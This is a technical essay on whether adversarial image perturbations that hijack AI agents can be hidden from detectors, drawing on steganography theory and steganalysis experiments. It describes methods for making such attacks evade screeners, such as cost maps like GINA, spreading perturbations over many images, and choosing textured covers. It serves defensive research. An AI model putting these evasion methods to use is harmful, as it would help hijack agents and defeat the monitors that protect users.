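### What an attacker gives up to stay hidden

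In the two-state example, the attacker gave up 1/6 of the agent's normal reward to stay hidden. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar trade-off in a different kind of attack, which poisons a model by adding false examples to its training data. A standard attack pushed each false example as far as allowed in the most damaging direction, which often left it far from all the genuine ones. Simple outlier detectors rated such examples the most unusual.

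The researchers then also required the attacker to keep the false example within a chosen distance of a genuine one. Most of the new examples no longer stood out on three real datasets, which covered spam, credit applications and votes in the US Congress. In a simpler test on artificial data without a detector, one false example among 50 genuine ones cut a model's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. With a distance filter, the most damaging example that could pass reduced accuracy only to about 94%.

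Frederickson and colleagues expected the same pattern in other models that are barely affected by small changes. They did not expect it to protect deep networks as well, and noted that altered images that fool these networks had proved very hard to detect.

More recent theory connects harm with detectability without relying on distance. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) derives, in a simplified setting, an upper limit on a classifier's expected loss on attacked images. The limit falls as the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together, as measured by the L1 divergence, the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Half of that sum is also the largest possible difference between a detector's detection rate and its false-alarm rate.

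A photograph of a panda shows a panda whether or not someone has altered it. When the image itself determines the right answer in this way, a classifier has the same error rate on two collections of images with the same distribution. A perfect illusory attack can do harm even though D is zero because, as in the two-state example, the attacker changes how the agent's observations relate to the true state, so the observation no longer determines the right action.

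An attack that hijacks an agent through a screenshot is closer to the classifier's case. Suppose a model writes the attacker's program on 90% of attacked screens and on one in a million clean ones. Running the model and checking for that program then detects 90% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of one in a million. By Cachin's bound, D must be at least 2.3 nats, however carefully the attacker disguises the pixels. The attacker can lower that minimum only by making the attack work less often. In practice, the defender would have to recognise the program as hostile without knowing it in advance.

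The bound is much weaker for attacks that push an agent towards something it often does anyway. If a shopping agent buys a certain product on 10% of clean pages and 30% of attacked ones, its behaviour implies only that D is at least 0.12 nats. Attacks that steer a choice could therefore be much harder to detect than attacks that make the agent write strange code. Whether they are depends on what else the perturbation changes in the image.

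### Distributions that nobody knows

A defender would need the probability of every possible image, both clean and attacked, to compute D for real screens. The number of possible 224-by-224-pixel images has more than 362,000 digits, and a screenshot is usually much larger.

Cachin warned that his results depend on how well the assumed distribution fits real data. If innocent messages were random bits, Alice could encrypt her message with a one-time pad (a random key as long as the message), and the result would be perfectly undetectable. But no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits, so the proof, though correct, would not apply to a real prison.

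Collecting more examples helps slowly. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a common method of estimating distributions whose error shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/(4+d)), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of values in each. Halving the error takes about 38 times as many samples when each has 17 values, the largest number in their experiments. With 150,528 values, it would take 2^37,633 times as many. Real images are far more regular than this calculation assumes, which is why trained detectors can work at all.

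The number of samples also limits how large a D anyone can confirm. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025), a paper about scoring AI answers, considers estimates that must hold for any underlying distribution. For measures based on KL divergence, the largest value such an estimate can guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each tenfold increase in samples raises that value by about the same amount.

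In practice, defenders replace the unknown distribution with a collection of clean images. *USAD* works this way, and its results depend on whether the collection resembles the images the system will process. The test can also flag those images because of harmless changes.

Experiments can still show that D is above a certain value. The detector that Bonnet and colleagues tested flagged 93.3% of altered images at 5% false alarms, which is possible only if D was at least about 2.4 nats for those images. A detector's failure shows much less about D, because a better detector might succeed. If a screener misses most attacks on real screens, we can't tell from that result alone how close it is to the theoretical limit.

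## Does the capacity limit on hidden messages also limit hidden attacks?

Nobody can compute D, the KL divergence between clean and altered images, for real photographs, but steganographers can work out how D changes as a picture gets larger. Their main result, the square root law, applies to imperfect hiding methods, which leave some statistical trace. The largest payload such a method can hide at a given risk of detection grows with the square root of the number of pixels. In the standard example, given in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2021), an image with four times as many pixels can hold only twice as many hidden bits at the same risk, so the number of bits per pixel halves.

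In 1996, the computer scientist Ross Anderson suspected that the rate at which Alice can safely alter material might fall towards zero as the warden sees more of it, because the warden can then estimate its statistics better. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) dates the square root conjecture to 2005 and the first proof to 2006. If attacks obeyed the same law, an attacker who altered every pixel by the same amount would be easier to catch on a large screen than on a small one.

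### Why the payload grows with the square root

Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, proves the simplest version for black-and-white pictures whose pixels are independent. Suppose that 40% of the pixels in clean pictures are white. Alice uses her secret key to pick a share r of the pixels, here the change rate, and overwrites them with the bits of her message, half of which are white. A picture with n pixels then carries n × r bits. For small r,

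D ≈ n × r² × I / 2

I is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a single pixel's distribution responds to a small change rate. In this example it is (0.5 − 0.4)² / (0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.042.

D is proportional to n because the divergences of independent pixels add up. It depends on the square of r because D is zero when r is zero and is never negative, so its curve has its lowest point at r = 0 and starts out flat. Halving the change rate cuts D to a quarter. To keep D constant as pictures grow, Alice has to reduce r in proportion to 1/√n, so her payload, n × r, grows as √n.

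The warden's best test here is to count the white pixels. A clean picture with a million pixels has 400,000 white ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 490. Hiding 10,000 bits raises the average by 1,000, or about two standard deviations.

| Pixels | Hidden bits | Change rate | D, in nats | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1% | 2.1 | 65% |
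| 4 million | 40,000 | 1% | 8.3 | 99% |
| 4 million | 20,000 | 0.5% | 2.1 | 65% |
| 4 million | 10,000 | 0.25% | 0.5 | 27% |

In the larger picture, Alice can hide twice the payload at half the rate without raising her risk of detection. The warden would almost always catch her if she kept the old rate, but she would be harder to detect if she sent only the old message.

Filler's theorem shows that if r shrinks more slowly than 1/√n as pictures grow, both error rates of the counting test tend to zero. If r shrinks faster, D tends to zero and every test fails. The proof assumes the warden has complete knowledge of clean pictures, but Filler notes that the law already applies to Alice once the warden can build any detector that beats guessing.

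Neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend on each other. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009) proved the law for covers in which each pixel depends on the one before it, provided that Alice's changes are independent of each other. Ker adds that the length of the secret key must grow at least in proportion to that of the message. With a shorter key, there are too few possible sets of altered pixels to keep the warden uncertain.

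Alice can gain a little by also encoding information in her choice of which pixels to change. With up to 10,000 changes among a million pixels, she can send at most about 81,000 bits. With up to 20,000 changes among four million, she can send at most about 182,000, which is 2.25 times as many instead of twice as many. The safe payload then grows as √n × log n, still far more slowly than the number of pixels, n.

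### Tests on real pictures

In *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008) tested three hiding methods against four detection methods, using uncompressed pictures and JPEGs. The results closely followed the law. Filler reprints one of the JPEG tests, in which the researchers measured the largest payload at a fixed detector error rate. They measured picture size, n, by the number of non-zero coefficients, the values that a JPEG file stores in place of pixels. Between about 16,000 and 250,000 coefficients, the payload grew as n^0.532 for an error rate of 10% and as n^0.535 for 25%. An exponent of 0.5 would match the law exactly, and an exponent of 1 would mean that the payload was proportional to picture size.

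In *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, Vlasov (2019) repeated the JPEG test with newer tools, on 9,539 photographs from one camera and 10,000 from a standard research collection. The hiding method, J-UNIWARD, concentrates its changes in textured areas, where they are harder to detect. The detector used 22,510 statistical features of each picture. Vlasov cropped every photograph to several sizes, from 320 × 240 up to 3072 × 2304 pixels in the single-camera set, and tested four rules for increasing the payload with picture size.

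As pictures grew, the detector became less accurate if the payload stayed the same and more accurate if the payload grew in proportion to the number of pixels, n. Its accuracy stayed roughly constant when the payload grew as √n, and was slightly steadier when it grew as √n × log n. Under the √n rule, the largest single-camera pictures held about 105,000 bits and the smallest about 11,000, although the largest had 92 times as many pixels. The smallest crops did not fit the pattern, because the detector found their payload, which came to 14% of the number of pixels, more easily.

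Cropping towards the centre can also change the mix of smooth and textured areas. *Payload Scaling for Adaptive Steganography* (2019) observed the expected scaling in real images when the crops kept the same distribution of costs, which are estimates of how much each pixel change adds to the risk of detection. The law therefore applies to images of different sizes with a similar mix of smooth and textured areas. A large screenshot with a plain background could be a worse place to hide a message than a small photograph of gravel. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) treats the law as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect methods.

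### How perfectly secure schemes escape

Alice can avoid the square root law in the black-and-white example by first encoding her message so that 40% of its bits are white. Overwritten pixels then follow the same distribution as clean ones, so I and D are both zero at any change rate. She can overwrite the whole picture and send about 0.97 bits per pixel, which makes the payload proportional to n. For methods that alter each pixel independently, Filler proves that the Fisher information is zero only if the scheme is perfectly secure, so the square root law applies to any such scheme that is not.

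Ker describes two ways to reach perfect security. One is to match the distribution of covers exactly, as Wang and Moulin's schemes do, but Alice can't do this for photographs. The other is for Alice and Bob to agree on a secret rule that reads a few bits from any picture, and for Alice to take photographs until one gives the right bits. A 10-bit message would take about 1,000 photographs on average, and each further bit would double the number.

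An attacker could also search ordinary photographs for one that already misleads the model. Nobody has altered such a picture, so a search for traces of alteration would find nothing. The attacker might find a photograph that makes a shopping agent misidentify a product, but would be very unlikely to find one that makes a model write one exact program.

The safe payload can also grow in proportion to n when the warden is unsure what normal looks like. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, studied messages hidden in the noise of a communication channel. The safe payload grew as √n when everyone knew the noise level exactly, but it could grow in proportion to n when they knew only a range for it.

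The same thing happens in the black-and-white example if the share of white pixels is spread evenly between 39% and 41% across clean pictures. Overwriting 1% of the pixels moves the share by only about 0.1 percentage points. No test on a single picture can then have a detection rate more than about 5.5 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, however many pixels the picture has. Pictures on the web vary far more than this, so a real screener may gain much less from a large picture than the square root law suggests.

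### The payload of an attack

One way to measure an attack's payload is to count the bits needed to specify the attacker's chosen output. If a model chooses each token from 128,000 possibilities, specifying a 33-token program takes at most about 560 bits, and a 52-token program at most about 880. Specifying one of 16 buttons takes 4 bits. These payloads are all far smaller than the 70,252 bits Vlasov hid in pictures of 2048 × 1536 pixels while aiming for a detector error rate of around 20%.

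That comparison makes attacks look much easier to hide than they are. Bob's software is built to read Alice's message from very few changes. The victim model has no such decoder, so the attacker has to alter the picture until the model's own calculations produce the chosen output. The number of bits in that output doesn't determine how large the alteration must be. Aichberger's team, for example, used the same pixel limit for their 33-token and 52-token programs.

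A better equivalent of the payload is the push, the distance the attacker must move the model's internal scores to make the chosen output the most likely. In a linear model, the push is the sum of the pixel changes, each multiplied by its weight. The smallest perturbation that produces a given push has an L2 norm equal to the push divided by the L2 norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). More sensitive models therefore need smaller perturbations for the same push, whatever the chosen output.

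Alice can also shorten her message if the risk is too high. An attacker who achieves half the necessary push usually gets nothing.

### Larger pictures can help either side

Consider again the detector that knows a picture apart from its random noise but does not know the direction of the perturbation. If L is the perturbation's L2 size, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is now the number of values in the picture (three per pixel), then for small perturbations

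D ≈ L⁴ / (4 × n × σ⁴)

If ρ is the average squared change to each value divided by σ², this becomes D ≈ n × ρ² / 4, which has the same form as Filler's formula. The squared size L² takes the place of the payload and can grow as √n without making detection easier, so L can grow only as the fourth root of n.

The table gives detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate, starting from the earlier example of a perturbation with an L2 size of 232 in noise with a standard deviation of 10.

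| Picture, in pixels | Same change to each value | Same total L2 size | L2 size grows as the fourth root of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 448 × 448 | 62% | 12% | 25% |
| 896 × 896 | 99% | 8% | 25% |

Attacks are thus easier to detect in larger images if the attacker has to change each value by a fixed amount, and harder to detect if the attacker needs only a fixed total change. This is an inference from idealised noise and the mathematics of hidden messages, not an experimental result about attacks.

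Which case applies depends on how large the pixel changes must be at higher resolutions to produce the required push. Under the linear argument that Goodfellow and his co-authors used, if the extra pixels have weights of the same average size, the necessary change to each value falls as 1/n and the total L2 size of the change falls as 1/√n. A larger picture would then help the attacker even more than the column for a fixed total size indicates.

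Resizing favours the defender. If the agent's software shrinks a 448 × 448 picture to 224 × 224 by averaging each block of four pixels, the attacker can change all four pixels in a block by the amount that the corresponding pixel in the small picture has to change, as in the column for the same change to each value. If the screener then inspects the shrunken picture, the detection rate rises from 62% to about 99%, because averaging halves the noise but leaves this perturbation intact. A perturbation that has to survive resizing can't use every pattern of pixels, and the defender knows which patterns survive.

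Experiments on agents give only indirect evidence on this question. Wu and colleagues found that attacks work better when the altered picture fills more of the screen, which suggests that a larger area gives the attacker more influence over the model for the same change per pixel. But they did not measure the smallest perturbation that worked on the same model at several resolutions, either in that test or in their test of different resolutions on GPT-4V. That measurement would show how L grows with n.

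Detection also depends on whether the defender knows the perturbation's direction. If the defender does, D is L² / (2σ²) regardless of the picture's size, so a larger picture does not help hide a fixed total change. Without a secret key like Alice's, the attacker can hide the direction only if many different perturbations would work.

### Small traces add up over many pictures

Alice can spread a message over many pictures (batch steganography), and the warden can combine the evidence from all of them before deciding whether she is hiding anything (pooled steganalysis). A square root law holds here too, so with 100 similar pictures Alice can safely send 10 times as much as with one, which is only a tenth as much per picture.

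Spreading helps Alice because the detectability of a payload in one picture grows with the square of the number of changes, as *Locally Square Distortion and Batch Steganographic Capacity* explains. If m changes in one picture have a detectability of m² in some unit, spreading them evenly over N pictures reduces the total to N × (m/N)², or m²/N. But if she makes m changes in every picture, the total is N × m².

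A detector that misses almost every altered picture can still detect that a collection has been altered. Suppose a hidden message shifts the detector's score by 0.3 standard deviations. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector catches 9% of such pictures when it tests them one at a time. If it averages 100 independent scores, the shift equals three standard deviations of the average, and it catches 91% of such collections at the same false-alarm rate.

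Alice can exceed square-root growth by choosing her pictures well. *Secure Payload Scaling For Source Adaptive Payload Allocation* (2024) found that the safe payload could grow as n^0.85, where n is now the number of pictures, over at least tens of thousands of pictures. Four times as many pictures can then carry 3.2 times the payload instead of twice.

In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025) attribute this to pictures that barely change a detector's score even when full of hidden data. In their experiments, Alice used a detector to find such pictures in collections of 16 to 4,096, and the researchers adjusted her payload to keep the warden's error rate at 20%. When Alice and the warden had the same detector and she kept the expected shift in score as equal as she could across pictures, the exponents ranged from just under 0.8 to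 0.85.

The sender's advantage shrank when she relied on a weaker detector than the warden's. With the same strategy, the exponents fell to between 0.50 and 0.66. When she completely filled the pictures that seemed safest, they fell to between 0.13 and 0.40, below the 0.5 that the square root law predicts for even spreading. An attacker could similarly look for pictures in which a screener detects very little, but misjudging the screener could make the attack easier to catch.

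Pooling also has practical difficulties. In 2010 Ker listed good pooling strategies as an open problem. Dworetzky and Fridrich derive the best strategy under their model, and it gives more weight to pictures whose scores a hidden message would shift more. The warden would need the clean originals to calculate those weights exactly, so the researchers used estimates and told the warden how much Alice had hidden in each picture. In *Explaining the Bag Gain in Batch Steganography*, the same two researchers examine how, at a fixed payload per picture, pooled detectors at first do worse as the collection grows, then improve as evidence accumulates.

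An attacker who needs only one success can alter a single picture, so the defender can't pool evidence across several. If that picture is a wallpaper that appears in 300 of the agent's screenshots, they provide little more evidence than one screenshot would, because each contains the same picture with the same noise.

Repeated attacks are easier to detect because a website can pool all the pictures that one account has posted. Suppose each picture contains a newly computed perturbation with an L2 size of 232 in noise with a standard deviation of 10. At a 5% false alarm rate, the energy test detects 25% of single pictures. With 10 pictures, the pooled test detects such an account 93% of the time, and with 100 it does so almost every time. To keep the risk for 16 pictures as low as the risk for one, the attacker would have to halve the L2 size in each. Alice can do the equivalent by sending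 fewer bits per picture, but a perturbation half the size may no longer change the model's output enough.

The attacker can also dilute the evidence by posting from many accounts or adding many clean pictures.

Reusing one perturbation on many pictures, as with a universal patch, makes the attack easier to detect. Once the defender has found some examples, they can subtract the clean picture from each and average the remainders, which cancels much of the noise and leaves an estimate of the patch. They can then search new pictures for that pattern. In the same idealised noise, a defender with an estimate from one example detects only 4% of further uses at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. With 10 examples they detect 89%, and with 100 almost all. These figures assume that the patch always appears in the same position and that the defender knows the clean pictures, which a real defender would have to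 estimate.

An attacker can instead compute one picture that works in many situations, as Aichberger's team did, and post it unchanged everywhere. The defender then has no different covers to average, but once a victim reports the picture, the defender can search for exact copies without a statistical test. Computing a new perturbation for every picture avoids both problems, but the attacker must repeat a long calculation each time.

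## Can detectors built for hidden messages find adversarial images?

A steganalyser, a detector built to find hidden messages, must detect changes of a single step in value in a small share of an image's pixels. Most adversarial perturbations change an image at least that much, so researchers have tested steganalysers on them. The detectors worked well when attackers didn't take them into account, but poorly against an attacker who used techniques for hiding messages.

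### How a steganalyser works

The shapes and colours in a picture are far stronger than the trace a steganalyser looks for. *Deep Learning for Image Steganography and Steganalysis* (Yousfi, 2022) describes the usual first step, a filter that suppresses this content. One common filter multiplies a pixel by −4, the pixels directly above, below and beside it by 2, and its four diagonal neighbours by −1, then adds the nine products. Where brightness rises steadily from left to right, the sum is zero. Raising the middle pixel by one step changes the sum to −4. But raising all nine pixels by one step leaves it at zero, so the filter misses changes that neighbouring pixels share.

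The filtered values are the picture's noise residual. The steganalyser rounds them, caps the large ones and counts how often each combination of neighbouring values occurs. A classifier trained on clean and altered pictures then uses these counts to decide whether a picture has been altered. Neighbouring residuals in a photograph are related, and changing each pixel separately disturbs that relation.

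For years researchers designed the counts by hand. A set called SPAM uses differences between neighbouring pixels and keeps those from −3 to 3, which gives seven possible values. Three differences in a row can form 343 combinations. SPAM tallies them once for rows and columns and once for diagonals, so it describes a picture with 686 numbers. Its larger successors, called rich models, include the Spatial Rich Model (SRM), which predicts each pixel in 45 different ways, counts groups of four neighbouring prediction errors, called residuals, and ends up with 34,671 numbers.

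Convolutional neural networks learn the filters and the classifier together. Early ones for steganalysis needed a filter fixed by hand in the first layer, but SRNet, introduced in *Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (2019), learns its own. SRNet keeps the full resolution through several layers because shrinking the picture early by merging neighbouring values, as object-recognition networks usually do, wipes out faint noise. When Yousfi displayed the output of SRNet's seventh layer, the images looked like noise residuals and outlines.

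Rich models add up evidence over the whole image, while neural networks can also use a trace confined to a small area. This difference could matter for agents, because an altered image often fills only about a tenth of the screen.

### Early tests on digits and photographs

Schöttle and colleagues built a simple detector for handwritten digits using the same nine-pixel filter, with every weight divided by four. They also tested it on attacks against a hardened network, one trained on attacked digits with the correct labels. At an L-infinity size of 0.30 of the full pixel range, the detector caught every attack on the ordinary network but only 4.7% of those on the hardened one. Attacks on the hardened network changed more pixels, and changed them more uniformly, so each altered pixel stayed close to the value predicted from its neighbours.

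The hardened network and the detector still complemented each other, because the network classified most attacked digits correctly until the perturbations were large enough for the detector to find. Together, they flagged or correctly classified at least 96% of the attacked digits at every perturbation size tested. With the ordinary network, the lowest figure was just above 50%.

*Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* moved from digits to 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and used SPAM and SRM to detect attacks on VGG-16, an older image classifier. Some steganalysis detectors estimate where a message hider would probably make changes, and the paper adapted this idea. The defender computes attacks on the suspect picture, aimed at 100 randomly chosen labels, to estimate which pixels an attacker would probably change,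 then gives those pixels more weight in the counts. This works because the map of likely changes looks much the same whether or not someone has already attacked the picture.

The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel value by the same amount in one step. DeepFool and C&W (named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner) search for a small L2 change.

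| Attack | SPAM | SRM | SRM with likely changes weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, two steps per number | 94%, 5% | 98%, 2% | 98%, 2% |
| DeepFool | 85%, 14% | 95%, 6% | 95%, 5% |
| C&W | 68%, 30% | 91%, 12% | 93%, 8% |

An earlier detector that examined the classifier's internal activity instead of the pixels scored only 52% to 53% on C&W, barely better than guessing.

These results came from favourable conditions, because each detector faced only the attack it had trained on. The researchers acknowledged that a real defender would not know the attack, and suggested running one detector for each common attack. Running several detectors produces more false alarms. With the weighted SRM detectors for the three attacks in the table and a fourth for a repeated version of FGSM, between 8% and 17% of clean pictures would set off at least one alarm, depending on how often the detectors err on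 the same pictures.

The FGSM changes were also large. At VGG-16's usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every color value by two steps gives an L2 size of about 776. Better attacks need changes only about a ninth as large.

### SRNet against four attacks

Bonnet and colleagues repeated the test with a newer classifier, EfficientNet-b0, and better attacks. They trained three steganalysers on 15,651 pairs of ImageNet pictures, each an original and a version altered by FGSM. They then took 1,000 other pictures and attacked the ones the classifier labelled correctly. The attacks included PGD, or projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps instead of one, and DDN, another method that searches for a small L2 change.

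| Attack | Success against the classifier | Average L2 size | SRM | Colour rich model | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89.7% | 286 | 72.0% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| PGD | 88.0% | 84 | 65.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| C&W | 89.7% | 97 | 68.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| DDN | 83.2% | 186 | 79.5% | 91.9% | 94.8% |

(The last three columns are detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate.)

PGD was the most dangerous of the four attacks, getting past both the classifier and SRNet in 5.9% of attempts (88.0% × 6.7%). Although SRNet was trained only on FGSM images, it detected C&W and DDN images slightly more often than FGSM ones, and its detection rate hardly depended on the L2 size of the perturbation. The colour rich model beat SRM with about half as many features. SRM used only brightness, and attacks on colour images apparently also disturb the relationships between colours.

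SRM did much worse here than in the earlier ImageNet study, and Bonnet's team could not reproduce that study's results. They suggested this was because their attacks were finer and because they had rounded every altered picture to whole pixel values, as an image file requires. Training on one attack and testing on others could also explain part of the gap.

A steganalyser that has never been trained on adversarial images may do poorly at detecting them. In *Adversarial Embedding*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2019) used adversarial perturbations to send messages. The sender alters pictures so that a classifier shared with the receiver gives them chosen labels, and the sequence of labels encodes the message. With ten possible labels, 52 bits take 16 pictures. The paper reports that available steganalysis tools did poorly at detecting these pictures. The pictures in its worked example are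 only 32 by 32 pixels, which gives a steganalyser very little data.

### Cost maps

Modern message hiders first estimate, for every pixel, how much a change there would help a detector. Changes help it little in gravel, leaves or hair, where the pixels are hard to predict anyway, and much more in clear sky. The sender then looks for the set of changes that carries the message while helping a detector least. Bonnet's team used the same approach but required the changes to fool a classifier instead of carrying a message.

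The MiPOD cost map treats the unpredictable part of each pixel as noise with its own standard deviation σ. It assigns a cost of ℓ²/σ² to changing the pixel by ℓ steps. Suppose each step of change to a pixel pushes the classifier towards the wrong label by an amount g, and these pushes add up. The lowest-cost attack then changes each pixel in proportion to g × σ². If the classifier is equally sensitive to two pixels and one has four times the σ of the other, the attack changes the noisier pixel 16 times as much.

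For example, suppose an image has 100 smooth pixels with σ = 1 and 100 textured pixels with σ = 4. Changing any pixel by one step moves the classifier's output one unit toward the attacker's goal, and the attacker needs 170 units.

| Method | Change per smooth pixel | Change per textured pixel | Total cost | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal changes | 0.85 | 0.85 | 77 | 12 |
| Cheapest changes | 0.1 | 1.6 | 17 | 16 |

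The cheapest attack is a third larger by L2, but its cost is less than a quarter as high. An attacker who minimises L2, as standard attacks do, would pick the equal changes and leave a clearer trace. (The Gaussian example used earlier to explain detection limits has the same logic, with the noise level varying between pictures instead of within one.)

Pixel values in real images must be whole numbers, so Bonnet's team started from a finished PGD attack and chose a nearby whole-number change for each value from either two or four candidates. More candidates give the attacker more freedom to cancel changes in smooth areas and make up for them in textured ones. After each adjustment, the team checked that the classifier still gave a wrong label.

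The experiments used three kinds of cost map. HILL computes costs from the same nine-pixel filter that steganalysers use, so a pixel has a high cost where the filter's output is small. MiPOD works as described above. GINA also coordinates neighbouring changes. It processes the image in 12 portions, four for each colour, and cuts the cost of a change to a ninth if it goes in the same direction as changes already made around it.

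| Cost map | Candidates per value | Average L2 size | Colour rich model | SRNet | Fools classifier and SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 84 | 81.2% | 93.3% | 5.9% |
| HILL | 4 | 105 | 72.4% | 85.5% | 12.9% |
| MiPOD | 4 | 114 | 72.0% | 82.6% | 15.3% |
| GINA | 2 | 168 | 5.4% | 44.2% | 49.1% |
| GINA | 4 | 232 | 3.8% | 20.7% | 69.9% |

The attack's success against the classifier alone stayed at about 88% throughout. (The paper's text reports the 69.9% for GINA with two candidates, but the rates in its table give 49.1% for two candidates and 69.9% for four.) The perturbation nearly tripled in size, to an average of about 0.6 steps per number, but the researchers judged it invisible even in the two most distorted pictures that escaped SRNet.

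Moving changes into texture explains only a small part of this reversal. HILL and MiPOD do that, and SRNet still detected more than 80% of their images. The large drop came with GINA, which makes neighbouring changes agree. The colour rich model flagged GINA images no more often than clean ones. A likely explanation is that a residual filter responds to differences between neighbouring pixels, so changes they share largely cancel out. The uniform changes that Schöttle and colleagues saw in attacks on their hardened network probably escaped detection for the same reason.

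Bonnet's team also attacked a hardened version of EfficientNet. The attack without a cost map fooled the classifier less often, in 71.8% of attempts, but SRNet caught only 87.5% of the images, so the share that fooled both rose from 5.9% to 9.0%. With GINA and four candidates, that share fell from 69.9% to 61.7%. SRNet had trained on attacks against the ordinary version, which may explain some of its extra misses. Still, hardening the classifier doesn't always strengthen the combined defence the way it did with the digits.

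None of these attacks used SRNet. The earlier ImageNet study expressed hope that its detector would be hard to evade because it was not a neural network, so an attacker could not directly reuse the methods that fool networks. A cost map gets around that protection because it requires only a general idea of what steganalysers detect.

### Retraining the detector

SRNet detected only 20.7% of GINA images, but it had not been trained on any. Steganographers usually test their own methods more strictly. Yousfi follows Kerckhoffs' principle, which assumes that the warden knows everything about the hiding method except the secret key, and so can train a detector on as many examples as she likes. By that standard, the 20.7% is close to a best case for the attacker. Bonnet's team left retraining to future work. Their follow-up, *Forensics Through Stega Glasses*, again found steganographic placement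 effective, this time against forensic detectors derived from steganalysis.

The nearest evidence on retraining comes from research on hiding messages. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Spatial Steganography Based on Probability-Controlled Adversarial Examples*, altered images containing hidden messages so that a detector would classify them as clean. This fooled only detectors that had not trained on such images; the others found them easily, because the extra alterations had made the images less like clean ones. *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography* (2018) also warns that a perturbation made to fool one detector can leave traces that another can find.

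Hiders can plan for retraining, though. Ma and colleagues limited how strongly their images pushed the detector towards "clean", and the restrained version was harder to detect than ordinary steganography. In *Exploiting Adversarial Embeddings for Better Steganography*, the hider and the detector improve in turn. In each round, the hider picks the stego images that are hardest for the best detector so far to catch. Starting from the J-UNIWARD hiding method, this raised the error of a network called Xu-Net from 7% to 20%, and that of a linear detector the hider had not targeted from 10% to 23%. Guessing would give 50%, so both detectors still worked, but retraining did not restore their original accuracy.

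A retrained SRNet would very probably catch more than 20.7% of GINA attacks, because these attacks disturb a picture heavily by steganographers' standards. Their average L2 size of 232 equals changing 36% of the picture's numbers by one step each. By comparison, hiding a message of 0.3 bits per pixel in a grey picture, a payload Yousfi uses in tests, can change as few as 4% of the pixels with ideal coding. Steganalysts also have better detectors now. Yousfi reports that networks trained to recognise objects and then retrained for steganalysis clearly outperformed SRNet on JPEG pictures. One of the best was an EfficientNet, as is the classifier in Bonnet's experiment.

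The defender can also estimate where the attacker's changes would go. The formulas used to choose which pixels to change are public, and a defender who runs the victim model can compute how sensitive it is to each pixel. SRNet, a detector of hidden messages, improved further when given a map of likely changes as a second input. A sender hiding a message has a secret key that keeps her exact choices random even when the detector has such a map. An attacker has no such key, but can add some randomness by computing the changes from a random starting point, as Ghamizi and colleagues did.

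Other detectors use more than the noise. Gao (2021), in *Detecting adversarial examples by additional evidence from noise domain*, gives a network both the colour picture and noise maps made with SRM filters to compare. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAA*, point out that adversarial images which work across models usually differ considerably from clean ones in the features a network computes from them, which makes evading a detector hard. They propose a camouflaged attack designed to remove that difference. An attacker who has to evade both a pixel detector and a feature detector has fewer perturbations to choose from, but may still find one that works.

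### From photographs to screens

The experiments by Schöttle's and Bonnet's teams and the earlier ImageNet study all used image classifiers and single pictures. An agent's screenshot contains large areas of plain white, grey or blue, where a cost map lets the attacker change few pixels. Yousfi shows a HILL map in which very smooth regions have costs so high that the hider never changes them. A rendered white background is even smoother. Its pixels can all have exactly the same value, so changing just one produces a residual where a clean page has none.

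Under the MiPOD model, the lowest possible detectability of an attack is the square of the required push divided by the sum of g² × σ² over all the pixels the attacker can change. Flat pixels add almost nothing to that sum. If the attacker has half as much equally noisy texture, the minimum detectability doubles.

An attacker who relies on a cost map made for photographs could misjudge where to hide changes near text. The edges of letters produce large residuals, so HILL would rate the area around them as safe to change. But software draws the same letter in the same font the same way each time, so a detector that knew how the page should look could spot a change there. This is an inference from how the maps work, not a measured result.

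Perturbations are easier to detect in flat areas of an image, which some attackers can avoid more easily than others. WebInject perturbs the whole visible page, including any plain background, so it should be the easiest of the agent attacks to detect from its residual. An attacker who posts a picture or supplies a wallpaper can choose a heavily textured image, such as a photograph of gravel. MIRAGE falls in between, because the dark pixels it alters may be smooth, which would make the changes easier for a steganalyser to detect.

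Attacks on agents also tend to need larger changes. The PGD images that SRNet caught 93.3% of the time had a typical change of about 0.2 steps per number, while the published agent attacks allowed individual changes of 16 to 32 steps. Making a model write an exact program probably takes a much stronger push than making a classifier confuse two labels. The minimum penalty for hiding an attack grows with the square of the push, so an attack that needs three times the push would incur nine times the penalty in the same picture. Hiding a working agent hijack could therefore be much harder than hiding a wrong label was for Bonnet's team, even in a picture full of texture.

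## Does a detector still work on images from a source it was not trained on?

Bonnet and colleagues trained and tested SRNet on photographs from a single collection, so its 93.3% detection rate may not hold for pictures from elsewhere. A picture's cover source is the whole process that produced it, from the camera or renderer through editing to compression. *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis* (Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne, 2024), a review of 102 papers, defines a source by the steps of that process, their order and their settings. These steps leave a pattern in the picture's noise. Cover-source mismatch occurs when a detector trained on pictures with one noise pattern is used on pictures with another, which makes it less accurate, sometimes no better than guessing.

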